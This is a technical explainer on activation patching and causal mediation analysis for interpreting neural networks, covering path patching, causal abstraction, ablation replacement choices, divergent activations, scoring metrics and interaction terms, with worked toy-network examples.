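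Summing individual effects approximated the joint effect well for attention heads but badly for neurons. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the sum over heads differed from the effect of patching them all together by 0.7% to 11.3%. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. The researchers concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may arise because the effect was measured as a ratio, and ratios compound. If 10,000 neurons each raised the ratio by 0.04%, their effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 55.

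Vig and colleagues also compared the pure and total indirect effects for every head and every sentence in one of their datasets. The two were nearly equal. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, and it explained 78% of the variation. The direct and indirect effects of a head therefore roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is so nonlinear.

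Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this agreement to the small size of the edit. Swapping one pronoun barely changes the activations, so the two effects can differ only slightly. But when they ranked GPT-2 small's heads on a gender-bias task by each effect, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.603. The two results are compatible because a few heads with large effects can dominate a fitted line, whereas a rank correlation gives equal weight to the many heads that do almost nothing and whose order can easily change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used a different intervention, patching the heads' outputs. Near-equality in one experiment is a poor reason to ignore the distinction in others.

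### Patching a path

An ordinary patch shows that a component matters but not how its influence reaches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component A that might act only through a later component B, or might act directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. *Path patching* can distinguish these cases because it passes the changed value to some of the later components and the original value to the rest. Researchers first used it in 2022 to study how one attention head affects another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes from input to output.

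They explain it with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The output is

*y* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input makes it possible to change one path at a time:

*y* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

Suppose *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ squares its input, and *x* is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input. The clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Noising *f*₀ in the ordinary way sets both *x*₁ and *x*₃ to 0, giving 1² + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10. Setting only *x*₁ to 0 gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so the direct path from *f*₀ to the output accounts for 2 of that drop. Setting only *x*₃ to 0 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the path through *f*₁ accounts for 8. The two effects add up to 10 because the paths meet only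 in the final addition.

The number of paths doubles with every layer of this kind, so 24 layers have almost 17 million. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test groups of paths. A researcher proposes that certain paths are important, feeds the contrast input to all the others at once, and measures how much the output changes. If the proposal is right, the output should hardly change.

One test of this method used a two-layer transformer that had learned to continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Nathan" and later reaches another "N", such a model predicts "athan". In the simplest explanation, one head labels each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses the labels to find where the current token appeared before, and copies what came next. The paths in this explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% is as bad as assuming that the induction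 heads do nothing and 100% means reproducing the model's error on every example. Adding the paths by which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing for matches on several preceding tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then noticed that one of the induction heads also tends to repeat earlier words regardless of context, and including those paths raised the score to 73.5%.

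A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority would score 100%, and the method would treat the other voters as unimportant.

### Which statistical assumptions still matter?

Estimating direct and indirect effects in people requires assumptions, several of which can't be tested with any data. Most of the assumptions concern missing information, and no information is missing in a neural network.

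| Assumption | In a study of people | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause of both the treatment and the mediator or outcome | Randomising the treatment guarantees it | The researcher chooses the input |
| No hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome | Usually impossible to verify | The input and the weights fix every activation |
| No variable affected by the treatment goes on to affect both the mediator and the outcome | Often false, and a serious obstacle | Almost always false, but no obstacle to the calculation |
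| Every relevant mediator value occurs under both treatments | The data must contain such cases | Patching creates the missing cases |
| Cross-world independence | Untestable without further assumptions | Unnecessary, because the researcher computes the mixed outcome |

The last row makes the largest difference. In the workshop example, the formula for group data gave 7, but the correct figure was 7.8. If the attendees were networks, an analyst could patch each one's confidence and measure the 7.8 directly.

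Measuring an indirect effect requires repeatable runs. Some forecasting models draw random samples while making a prediction, and a researcher must then use the same draws in each run. Otherwise, some of the measured change will come from differences between the draws.

The third assumption fails in almost every transformer because an early activation influences a later head and also reaches the output through the residual stream, bypassing that head. Unlike with the heart rhythms in the cardiac-arrest study, however, the researcher has stored the early activation's values under both inputs.

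Vaidyanathan and colleagues see this bypass as a reason to doubt that patching isolates a component's contribution, and cite statistical work on when such effects can be recovered from experiments. That work concerns estimation, which is not the problem here because the patched run gives the exact value of the quantity as defined. They separately prove that the total indirect effect includes an interaction between the component and whatever bypasses it, which holds even when the effect is known exactly.

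The fourth assumption still poses a problem. Patching *h*₁ in the two-activation network makes one activation 1 and the other 0, a combination that neither of the two inputs produces and perhaps no input does. The network still returns a number, but that number may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

### What still depends on the researcher?

The effect is exact, but only for the inputs and the component that the researcher chose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show why the inputs matter with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", to which GPT-2 tends to add a larger number. GPT-2 small continued with a number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 82.5% when the researchers gave one head a noisy version of the input, and to 83.9% when they did this to another head. When they instead used each head's activations from a prompt with a different number, the rate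 barely changed (88.0% and 88.3%). The researchers suspect that these heads help the model recognise that it is looking at a number, regardless of which one. Comparing two numbers can't show this role, because both inputs contain a number, but it is better for finding heads that respond to the number's size.

The choice of component can matter just as much. In the two-activation network, *h*₁ has a total indirect effect of 0 and a pure indirect effect of 10. Treating *h*₁ and *h*₂ as a single component makes both effects 10. The network doesn't determine which grouping is right. Mueller and colleagues note that a meaningful quantity often corresponds to a weighted combination of many neurons, which patching neurons one by one may miss. Testing every group is impractical because *n* neurons form 2ⁿ groups.

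Results for one pair of inputs may not hold for another. Suppose a different clean input sets *h*₁ to 1 and *h*₂ to 0. The output is again 10, but noising *h*₁ now removes all of it. Researchers usually average over many pairs, which introduces sampling error, and the average describes only inputs like those in the sample. Goldowsky-Dill et al. and Heimersheim and Nanda both warn against generalizing to other kinds of input.

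Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that confounding is a problem for networks too. They were looking for the parts of a language model responsible for toxic answers. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so they worry that existing methods, including activation patching, pick out neurons that respond to politics in general. Their causal diagram has arrows from the topic to both the prompt and the toxicity of the answer, which makes the topic a confounder.

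The argument fails as an objection to the score itself, and its weak point is the second arrow. A language model receives only the prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, the topic can't influence the answer in any other way. If later layers don't use a neuron's output, patching the neuron doesn't change the answer, even if it is active when the topic is politics and its activity closely tracks toxicity across the dataset. A neuron contributes to the answer's toxicity for a given pair of prompts if patching it changes that toxicity.

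Confounding can make a common interpretation of the score wrong. If every toxic prompt in a dataset is about politics and every harmless one is about gardening, each pair differs in both toxicity and topic, just as the two houses differed in both area and age. A researcher might then label a neuron "toxic" when it actually responds to politics. When the treatment is a feature of prompts, such as toxicity, rather than the whole prompt, topic is an ordinary confounder. The simplest remedy is to compare toxic and harmless prompts on the same topic.

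Fotouhi and colleagues did no patching, so their experiments don't settle whether topic distorts patching scores. They ran each prompt once and estimated the indirect effects by reweighting the results, as a statistician would with data on people. Reweighting needs similar activations to occur with different prompts, but in a deterministic network the prompt fixes the activations. Patching avoids this problem. The researchers compressed both prompts and activations to 25 numbers to make overlap more likely. After they adjusted for topic, responsibility for toxicity looked more evenly spread across the MLPs of two models. However, they had divided the prompts into just three topics, whose rates of toxic answers ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7% in one model and from 4.8% to 5.9% in the other. The obvious check is to disable the MLPs they identified and see whether toxicity falls, which they left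 for future work.

### From a mediator to an algorithm

A patching score shows that an activation affects the output, but not what the activation represents. Researchers can study both with the theory of *causal abstraction*, by testing whether a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, faithfully summarizes a complicated one, such as a network. They match each variable in the algorithm to a group of activations and specify how to translate the activations' values into the variable's values. The summary is faithful if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

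*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which only three variables summarize the network: *X* is the whole input, *Z* the chosen activations and *Y* the output. In general, *Y* depends on both *Z* and *X*, because some of the input's influence bypasses the chosen activations. If *Y* depends on *Z* alone, the summary is a chain, *X* → *Z* → *Y*, and the indirect effect equals the total effect. The paper calls this complete mediation. It holds in the two-activation network when *Z* contains both *h*₁ and *h*₂.

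If a network is a chain through a component, that component completely mediates the effect, but the converse doesn't hold. Geiger and colleagues use the total indirect effect, which noising measures. In the AND network, noising *h*₁ alone removes all 10 units of output, so by their definition *h*₁ completely mediates the effect for that pair of inputs. But the network isn't a chain through *h*₁, since *h*₂ also affects the output.

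With more variables, a researcher can test what an activation represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *i* + *j*, stores the result in a certain activation, and then adds *k*. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, then repeats the run with that activation replaced by its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Mediation analysis would measure only how much the output changed, whereas causal abstraction predicts the amount, so an output of 9 would count against the hypothesis even though the activation has an effect. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a small network in which an activation equals *i* + *j* but has an output weight of zero, so replacing it would leave the output at 6.

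The framework also lets a researcher insert activations from different inputs into the same run, for example *i* + *j* from one sum and *k* from another. It also covers path patching, which nests one intervention inside another. The researcher first computes the value a later component would have if only the chosen earlier component changed, then inserts that value into a fresh run. When a quantity is spread over many neurons, the program converts the activations to new coordinates with a reversible transformation, such as a rotation, replaces one coordinate, and converts them back.

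Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define degrees of faithfulness. One measure is the proportion of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For numerical outputs, an average distance can be more informative. For example, they approximate a model that adds whole numbers with one that handles only multiples of ten. Both numbers are rounded down before they are added, and the result is compared with the true total, also rounded down. The result is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

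All of this requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, which an analyst still looking for the source of an absurd forecast won't have yet. Patching needs only two inputs and a list of components.

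## What should replace the activation, and how should the change be scored?

In the toy house-price network, neuron C is always 1, so replacing it with zero gives a score of 40, but replacing it with its value from another house gives a score of 0. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that such results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference data, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

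### Six replacements

| Replacement | What the score measures | Mediated effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of the component having any output at all | No, unless a contrast input happens to give zero |
| Average over a dataset | The effect of what is unusual about this input | Not in general |
| Value from a run with noise added to the input | The effect of the information that the noise destroys | Only if a noisy input counts as an input |
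| Value from a matched input | The effect of whatever differs between the two inputs | Yes |
| Value from a random input | The effect of everything the component carries about this input | Yes, averaged over many contrast inputs |
| Optimised constant | The loss of accuracy that no constant can avoid | No |

A mediated effect is part of the change in output between two inputs, so it needs a contrast input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a dataset average is an activation no input produces, so it defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction. Replacing an activation with an average or with zero still has a causal effect on the output, but that effect isn't a share of any total effect.

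*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. For example, moving neuron C's contribution of 40 into the final layer's constant would leave every prediction the same but cut C's score under zero ablation from 40 to 0.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation generally measure unrelated quantities, using a model that adds up its components' contributions. Suppose a component has the value *α* on the input being run and *α* + *δ* on the other input, and its output weight is *β*. Patching the component changes the sum by *βδ*, while removing it changes the sum by −*βα*, and neither change bounds the other. For C, *δ* is 0 and *α* is 1, so patching it has no effect but ablating it may. If an activation is 0 on this input and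 5 on the other, ablating it does nothing and patching it may do a lot.

Matched inputs let a researcher choose which property to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version shows where the model stores the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. But patching misses anything the two inputs share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes pairs of programming prompts in which both prompts used the same variable name. Patching did not detect the part of the network that copied the name to the end of the prompt, although the task required this copying. Replacing activations with their average over the dataset can reveal this part, because the name varied from pair to pair.

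*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the main argument for using matched inputs instead of noise. In the noise method, a researcher adds large random numbers to the vectors for a few key words, then restores clean activations one component at a time. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, this method produced a peak effect in the middle layers two to five times as high as the one with matched words. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, matched words gave sharper results.

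Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network instead of just removing information. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". On clean prompts, the few heads that do the final copying placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, their attention was split between the two names (0.26 to 0.21). Restoring the heads that direct these copying heads brought back the full preference for "Mary" when the corrupted prompt was a matched sentence (1.04, where 1 is complete), but only half of it under noise (0.49). They call the evidence tentative, but it supports their advice to use matched words whenever possible.

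Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To minimise spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant

*a*\* = argmin over *a* of E[*L*(*f*(*X*, *a*), *f*(*X*))],

where *f*(*X*) is the network's normal output, *f*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* is a measure of error. They find *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the average. Zero, the average and a random input's value all delete everything the component knew about the input, as *a*\* does, so any damage beyond that of *a*\* must be spoofing. On the sentences about John and Mary, the median component's loss under *a*\* was 33.0% of its loss with the average, 17.7% with random inputs and 11.1% with zero.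 By this reckoning, most of what the standard ablations measured was spoofing.

If later layers only add the activation to the prediction and *L* is squared error, *a*\* is the average activation. In a nonlinear network, *a*\* can differ from the average. Suppose the output is *h*², and *h* is −1 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, so the output is always 1. The average of *h* is 0, a value it never takes, and using it changes every output to 0. Using the optimised constant, which is 1 or −1, changes nothing. This is the correct result because the output doesn't depend on which of the two values *h* has.

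The choice of replacement seems to matter less when the effect is large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give sums that were one too high. Ablating a few heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the prompt. Rankings of weaker components depend more on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's heads one at a time and checked how well the ranking picked out known backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with random inputs, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with the average.

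### Values the network never produces

Even a matched input can put a network in an impossible state. Consider a network with the output

*y* = 10*h*₁ + 50 ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂),

in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal on every input. The second term is then always zero. If both activations are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input, the outputs are 10 and 0. But denoising *h*₁ alone gives *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0, and the output jumps to 60. The pure indirect effect is six times the total effect, and most of it comes from a term that never operates on a real input.

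Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching some of a vector's coordinates will almost always eventually produce combinations of values that don't occur naturally. For example, if the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r*, taking one coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and the other from its topmost point gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same happens with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. The researchers also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in activation space to patch.

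An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part of it has no effect on later layers. This is true of any value of neuron A in the house-price network. More generally, adding a vector *v* to an activation has no effect on a layer with weights *W* if *Wv* = 0.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In the example with an output of 60, the output is visibly too high, but they also construct a case where the output looks right. A small network outputs a positive score for class A and zero for class B, and one of its three neurons is inactive on every natural input. They add the average difference between the two classes to a class B activation, and the score becomes positive, as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole score comes from the normally inactive neuron.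 In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing it in one context could miss the problem.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. The intervention shows that changing the activation can control the output, but not that the network normally produces the output that way.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. It measures how far each patched vector is from the average of natural vectors that represent what the patched one is meant to represent. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still gave the intended class more than 99% of the time. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty also lowered divergence without reducing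 accuracy. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless, and Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower. Ordinary patching can't use this penalty because it copies values without training.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested ways of detecting the harmful cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of the distance between patched and natural activations did worse than chance at detecting these interventions, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better test was to force later neurons back into their natural ranges and measure how much of the model's preference disappeared.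 This identified the harmful cases well when individual neurons had left their ranges, but unreliably when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions on unmodified models relied on out-of-range neurons, and none of the full patches did. This is some reassurance about ordinary patching, but the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range. The models were also choosing between two words, so the results don't show how often a patch distorts the size of a predicted number.

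### Scoring a change in a number

The simplest score is the raw change in the output's units. If a patch lowers a predicted price from €470,000 to €440,000, its effect is €30,000. To compare effects on different targets, researchers can divide by a standard deviation, as Gupta and colleagues do for TabPFN's heads. The score then depends on the dataset as well as the network. An effect of €30,000 is 0.3 standard deviations in a city where prices have a standard deviation of €100,000, but 1.5 in a suburb where it is €20,000.

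Many studies use a restoration ratio instead:

(patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast).

With denoising, this score is the pure indirect effect as a share of the total effect. It is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores the clean output, but it can fall outside this range. One of TabPFN's heads scored −25.5% because patching in its clean activation moved the prediction further from the clean output.

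The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and contrast outputs are close. A change of 0.5 is 5% of a gap of 10 but 500% of a gap of 0.1. Averaging these two ratios gives about 250%, whereas dividing the average change by the average gap gives about 10%. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of how language models read code with misleading comments, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) therefore checked their results after excluding pairs with gaps below 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. A similar filter in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs on one task. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) reports only that no gap was below 0.000001, which rules out division by almost exactly zero, but ratios could still reach the thousands.

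However, filtering out pairs with a small gap can discard pairs in which large effects cancel. In the toy network, a 10-year-old house of 100 square metres and a 40-year-old house of 120 square metres both have a price of 320, because the extra area adds 60 and the extra age subtracts 60. If a network computed these two contributions in separate neurons, each neuron would have a large effect, but the filter would discard the pair.

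Effects can also cancel across a dataset. Gupta and colleagues first made contrast inputs by randomly replacing 25 of the 50 features in a table. This raised some predictions and lowered others, leaving an average gap of only about −0.05. Some heads seemed to restore large percentages of that gap, but the results changed with the random seed. They treated these results as uninformative and instead raised ten features by 3, which produced a gap of −1.81. Averaging absolute effects prevents cancellation, though both the signed and absolute averages are informative. For example, a component that raises half the predictions by 20 and lowers the other half by 20 has an average effect of 0 and an average absolute effect of 20.

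Dividing the change by the original prediction has a different problem, which is that the percentage depends on the target's zero point. When Gupta and colleagues ablated one part of TabPFN's representation, the prediction fell from 4.117 to −0.32, a drop of 108%. They attribute the excess over 100% to the change of sign, not to a stronger effect. If every target value had been 10 higher, the same absolute drop would have been 31%.

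Some studies score the change in a model's error rather than in its prediction. Suppose the prediction is too high by *e*, and an ablation shifts it by *d*. The squared error then changes by

(*e* + *d*)² − *e*² = 2*ed* + *d*².

If the model predicts 470 for a house that sells for 450, lowering the prediction by 20 removes the error. Lowering it by 40 leaves the squared error at 400, so a component with twice the influence would score zero. If the house sells for 490 instead, lowering the prediction by 20 raises the squared error from 400 to 1,600. A rise in error therefore indicates that a component was making the model more accurate, not how far it moved the prediction. Li and Janson measure error against the network's original prediction, not the true answer. With squared error, *e* is then 0 and the score is *d*², which can't cancel but doesn't show the direction of the shift.

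For a forecast that is a whole distribution, a common measure of error is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *y* is the outcome and *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model considers demands of 90 and 110 equally likely and the actual demand is 100. The CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. If an ablation spreads the forecast to 80 and 120, the CRPS doubles to 10, although the mean forecast is still 100. The reverse can happen too. With a forecast of a single value, CRPS is the absolute error, so moving the forecast from 90 to 110 shifts the prediction by 20 but leaves the score at 10.

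### Money or logarithms?

Suppose two activations each double a predicted price. The contrast price is 100 and the clean price is 400.

| Clean activations | Price | Logarithm of price (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 6.64 |
| One | 200 | 7.64 |
| Both | 400 | 8.64 |

When the output is scored in money, restoring one activation in the contrast run adds 100, which is its pure indirect effect. Removing it from the clean run subtracts 200, which is its total indirect effect. The interaction term is the difference, 100. When the same interventions on the same network are scored on a logarithmic scale, both effects are 1 and the interaction is zero.

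Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for the interaction when one number represents the component and another represents everything that bypasses it. The interaction is the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the average curvature of the readout between the four runs. Here both changes are 1 and the average curvature of the price is 100, so the interaction is 100. Taking the logarithm of the price makes the readout linear, so the interaction becomes zero.

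Logarithms can also create an interaction. If each activation added 100 to the price instead of doubling it, the outputs would be 100, 200 and 300. The effects would not interact in money, but on the logarithmic scale the pure effect would be 1 and the total indirect effect 0.58. So an interaction on one scale doesn't prove that two components work together. Some interactions remain on every increasing scale. In the earlier network where either of two activations was enough, the outputs were 0, 10, 10 and 10. No increasing function can make those effects additive, because the second activation contributes nothing once the first is present.

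For a single pair of inputs, switching to logarithms can't change the ranking of the components, since every patched output is compared with the same baseline. But it can change their ranking by average effect over several pairs. Suppose one component raises the predicted price of an expensive house from 1,000 to 1,100 euros and has no effect on a cheap one, while another raises the cheap house from 100 to 150 euros and has no effect on the expensive one. The first has the larger average effect in euros, and the second has the larger average effect in logarithms. A seller probably wants the answer in euros. Logarithms are more natural for studying the mechanism of a network whose final layer outputs the logarithm of the price, because the components' contributions add up on that scale.

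### Numbers written as text

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same argument for language models. Before a model assigns probabilities to tokens, it gives each token a score called a *logit*, then converts the scores with

*p*ᵢ = exp(*ℓ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*ℓ*ⱼ).

Components add to logits, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. If a component raises a logit by 2, the probability might rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. This is a reason to put most trust in the *logit difference*, the logit of the clean answer minus that of the contrast answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

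Scoring by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name, "Mary", had an average probability of 0.03 on the contrast input, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They missed a head known to work against the correct name when scoring by probability, but found it when scoring by logit difference.

For numbers, though, the logit difference ignores every candidate except two. Suppose a model can answer 10, 80 or 90. It gives 90 a probability of 98% on the clean input and 10 a probability of 98% on the contrast input, with 1% for each of the other answers. Here are the restoration ratios for three possible patched runs:

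| Probabilities of 10, 80 and 90 | Logit difference | Log-probability of 90 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 50% | 0% | 88% |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 50% | 76% | 63% |

In the first run, the model predicts 80, which is close to the clean answer. The expected value reflects this closeness, but the log-probability does not. In the second, the model is split between the original answers. In the third, the patch has left it with no preference, yet every measure shows at least half the clean behaviour restored. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can give this kind of false positive, because the model favours the contrast answer so strongly in the contrast run that almost any damage counts as an improvement. They advise checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*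 (2026) does so by reporting the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference.

The expected value is the only one of the three that uses the distances between numbers, but a tiny probability of a huge number can distort it, as Song and Bahri warned. Other studies adapt the standard measures:

- *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses tasks in which any sufficiently large two-digit number is correct. The readout is the total probability of the correct numbers minus that of the incorrect ones.
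- *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original confidence rating with the average logit of the nine other ratings. It also converts the chosen rating to a number, so "highly likely", which covers 0.8 to 0.9, becomes 0.85.
- *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Comparing only the first tokens would not distinguish 1.23 from 1.45 if both begin with the token "1".

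The results of one recent test support different choices from the usual advice. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads a table of numbers and writes a formula to fit them. They searched for small groups of components that could still make it write a particular operation, such as a logarithm, when they patched everything else. For the replacement values, they compared dataset averages with activations from contrast inputs containing other operations. The contrast activations often failed to remove the behaviour. Even when they used these to patch every component in the part of the model they studied, addition stayed among the model's top three predictions 99% of the time.

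They also compared scoring a group by its accuracy with scoring it by the logit of the correct operation. One group chosen by logit for the logarithm never ranked the logarithm first, although the full model did so 31% of the time. Replacing activations with dataset averages and scoring by accuracy was the most reliable combination. This only partly conflicts with Heimersheim and Nanda, who consider accuracy suitable for confirming that a group of components is sufficient but prefer logits for finding the components. However, the group chosen by accuracy for the logarithm did not reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully either, since it ranked the logarithm first 66% of the time, more than twice as often as the full model.

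## Why do the effects of single activations not add up?

In the toy network where either of two activations is enough to produce the output of 10, the noising scores of *h*₁ and *h*₂ sum to 0 and their denoising scores sum to 20. Noising both activations at once has an effect of 10, and so does denoising both.

The interaction term explains the mismatch. For *h*₁, it is the clean output, minus the output when only *h*₁ is clean, minus the output when only *h*₂ is clean, plus the contrast output:

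10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10.

The interaction is negative because *h*₁ adds 10 to the output when *h*₂ is missing but nothing when *h*₂ is present. In the network that needs both activations, the same calculation gives 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10, because *h*₁ adds nothing alone but adds 10 when *h*₂ is present.

Effects can fail to add up even without an interaction. Suppose *h*₁ copies the input, *h*₂ equals 2*h*₁, and the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. When the input goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 3. Noising *h*₁ removes all 3, since *h*₂ falls with it, and noising *h*₂ removes 2. The effects sum to 5 rather than 3 because the 2 units that travel from *h*₁ through *h*₂ are counted in both.

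| Network | Interaction term | Sum of noising effects | Sum of denoising effects | Effect of patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either activation is enough | −10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Both activations are needed | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| One activation feeds the other | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

### Interaction as curvature

The curvature formula for the interaction, given earlier for single numbers, also has a version for vectors, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for transformers.

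Let *z*′ be the residual stream on the contrast input, at the point where the component writes to it. Setting the component to its clean value adds a vector *u* to the stream, and setting everything that bypasses the component to its clean value adds a vector *v*. The later layers map the stream *z* to a readout Ψ(*z*). The four runs give Ψ at *z*′, *z*′ + *u*, *z*′ + *v* and *z*′ + *u* + *v*, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

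To move between the corners gradually, define

*g*(*s*, *t*) = Ψ(*z*′ + *su* + *tv*), with *s* and *t* between 0 and 1.

The pure indirect effect is the change in *g* as *s* goes from 0 to 1 while *t* stays at 0. The total indirect effect is the same change with *t* at 1. The interaction is the difference between them, which depends on how much the slope in *s* changes as *t* increases:

interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²*g* / ∂*s* ∂*t*) *ds dt* = *u*ᵀ *H̄* *v*.

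*H̄* is the Hessian, the matrix of the readout's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how much changing coordinate *j* alters the effect of coordinate *i*.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, a house's floor area and its district's rate, and the readout is their product. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. If the component adds 50 square metres and the bypass adds 3 to the rate, the interaction is 50 × 1 × 3 = 150, which matches the gap between the two indirect effects in the earlier example. If the bypass had added floor area instead, the interaction would have been zero.

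The formula also limits the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × (the largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram).

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, and the curvature is the largest absolute second derivative in any direction. Bringing the two inputs closer together therefore tends to shrink the interaction faster than the effects. With 25 extra square metres and a rate increase of 1.5, the pure indirect effect in the example halves to 75, but the interaction falls to a quarter, 37.5.

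The interaction is zero if the input change leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the readout add. The integral requires a smooth readout, so it doesn't apply to networks with ReLU, but four runs are enough to calculate the interaction in any network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the role of distance by gradually moving the patched values of six attention heads from clean to contrast. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, and its sign varied between heads. They also examined 129 small transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from short programs. In 99 of them, no interaction reached 0.00001, largely because the compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, a separation that ordinary trained networks lack.

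### The path around every component

This kind of interaction is between a component and its bypass, so a network with no bypass would not have it. A transformer has a bypass around every component. In the formula for a layer, *h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), the stream *h* appears twice on the right, as the input to attention and as the copy that skips it. For a single head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

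In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl developed a general way to describe effects along chosen paths, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply to transformers. To calculate a *path-specific effect*, we choose some of the arrows in a causal diagram, then give each variable clean values along those arrows and contrast values along the rest. The effect is the resulting output minus the contrast output. Choosing every arrow except those that bypass a component gives the pure indirect effect, and choosing every arrow except the one from the component to the stream gives the pure direct effect. Neither effect includes the interaction, which appears only when both paths carry clean values.

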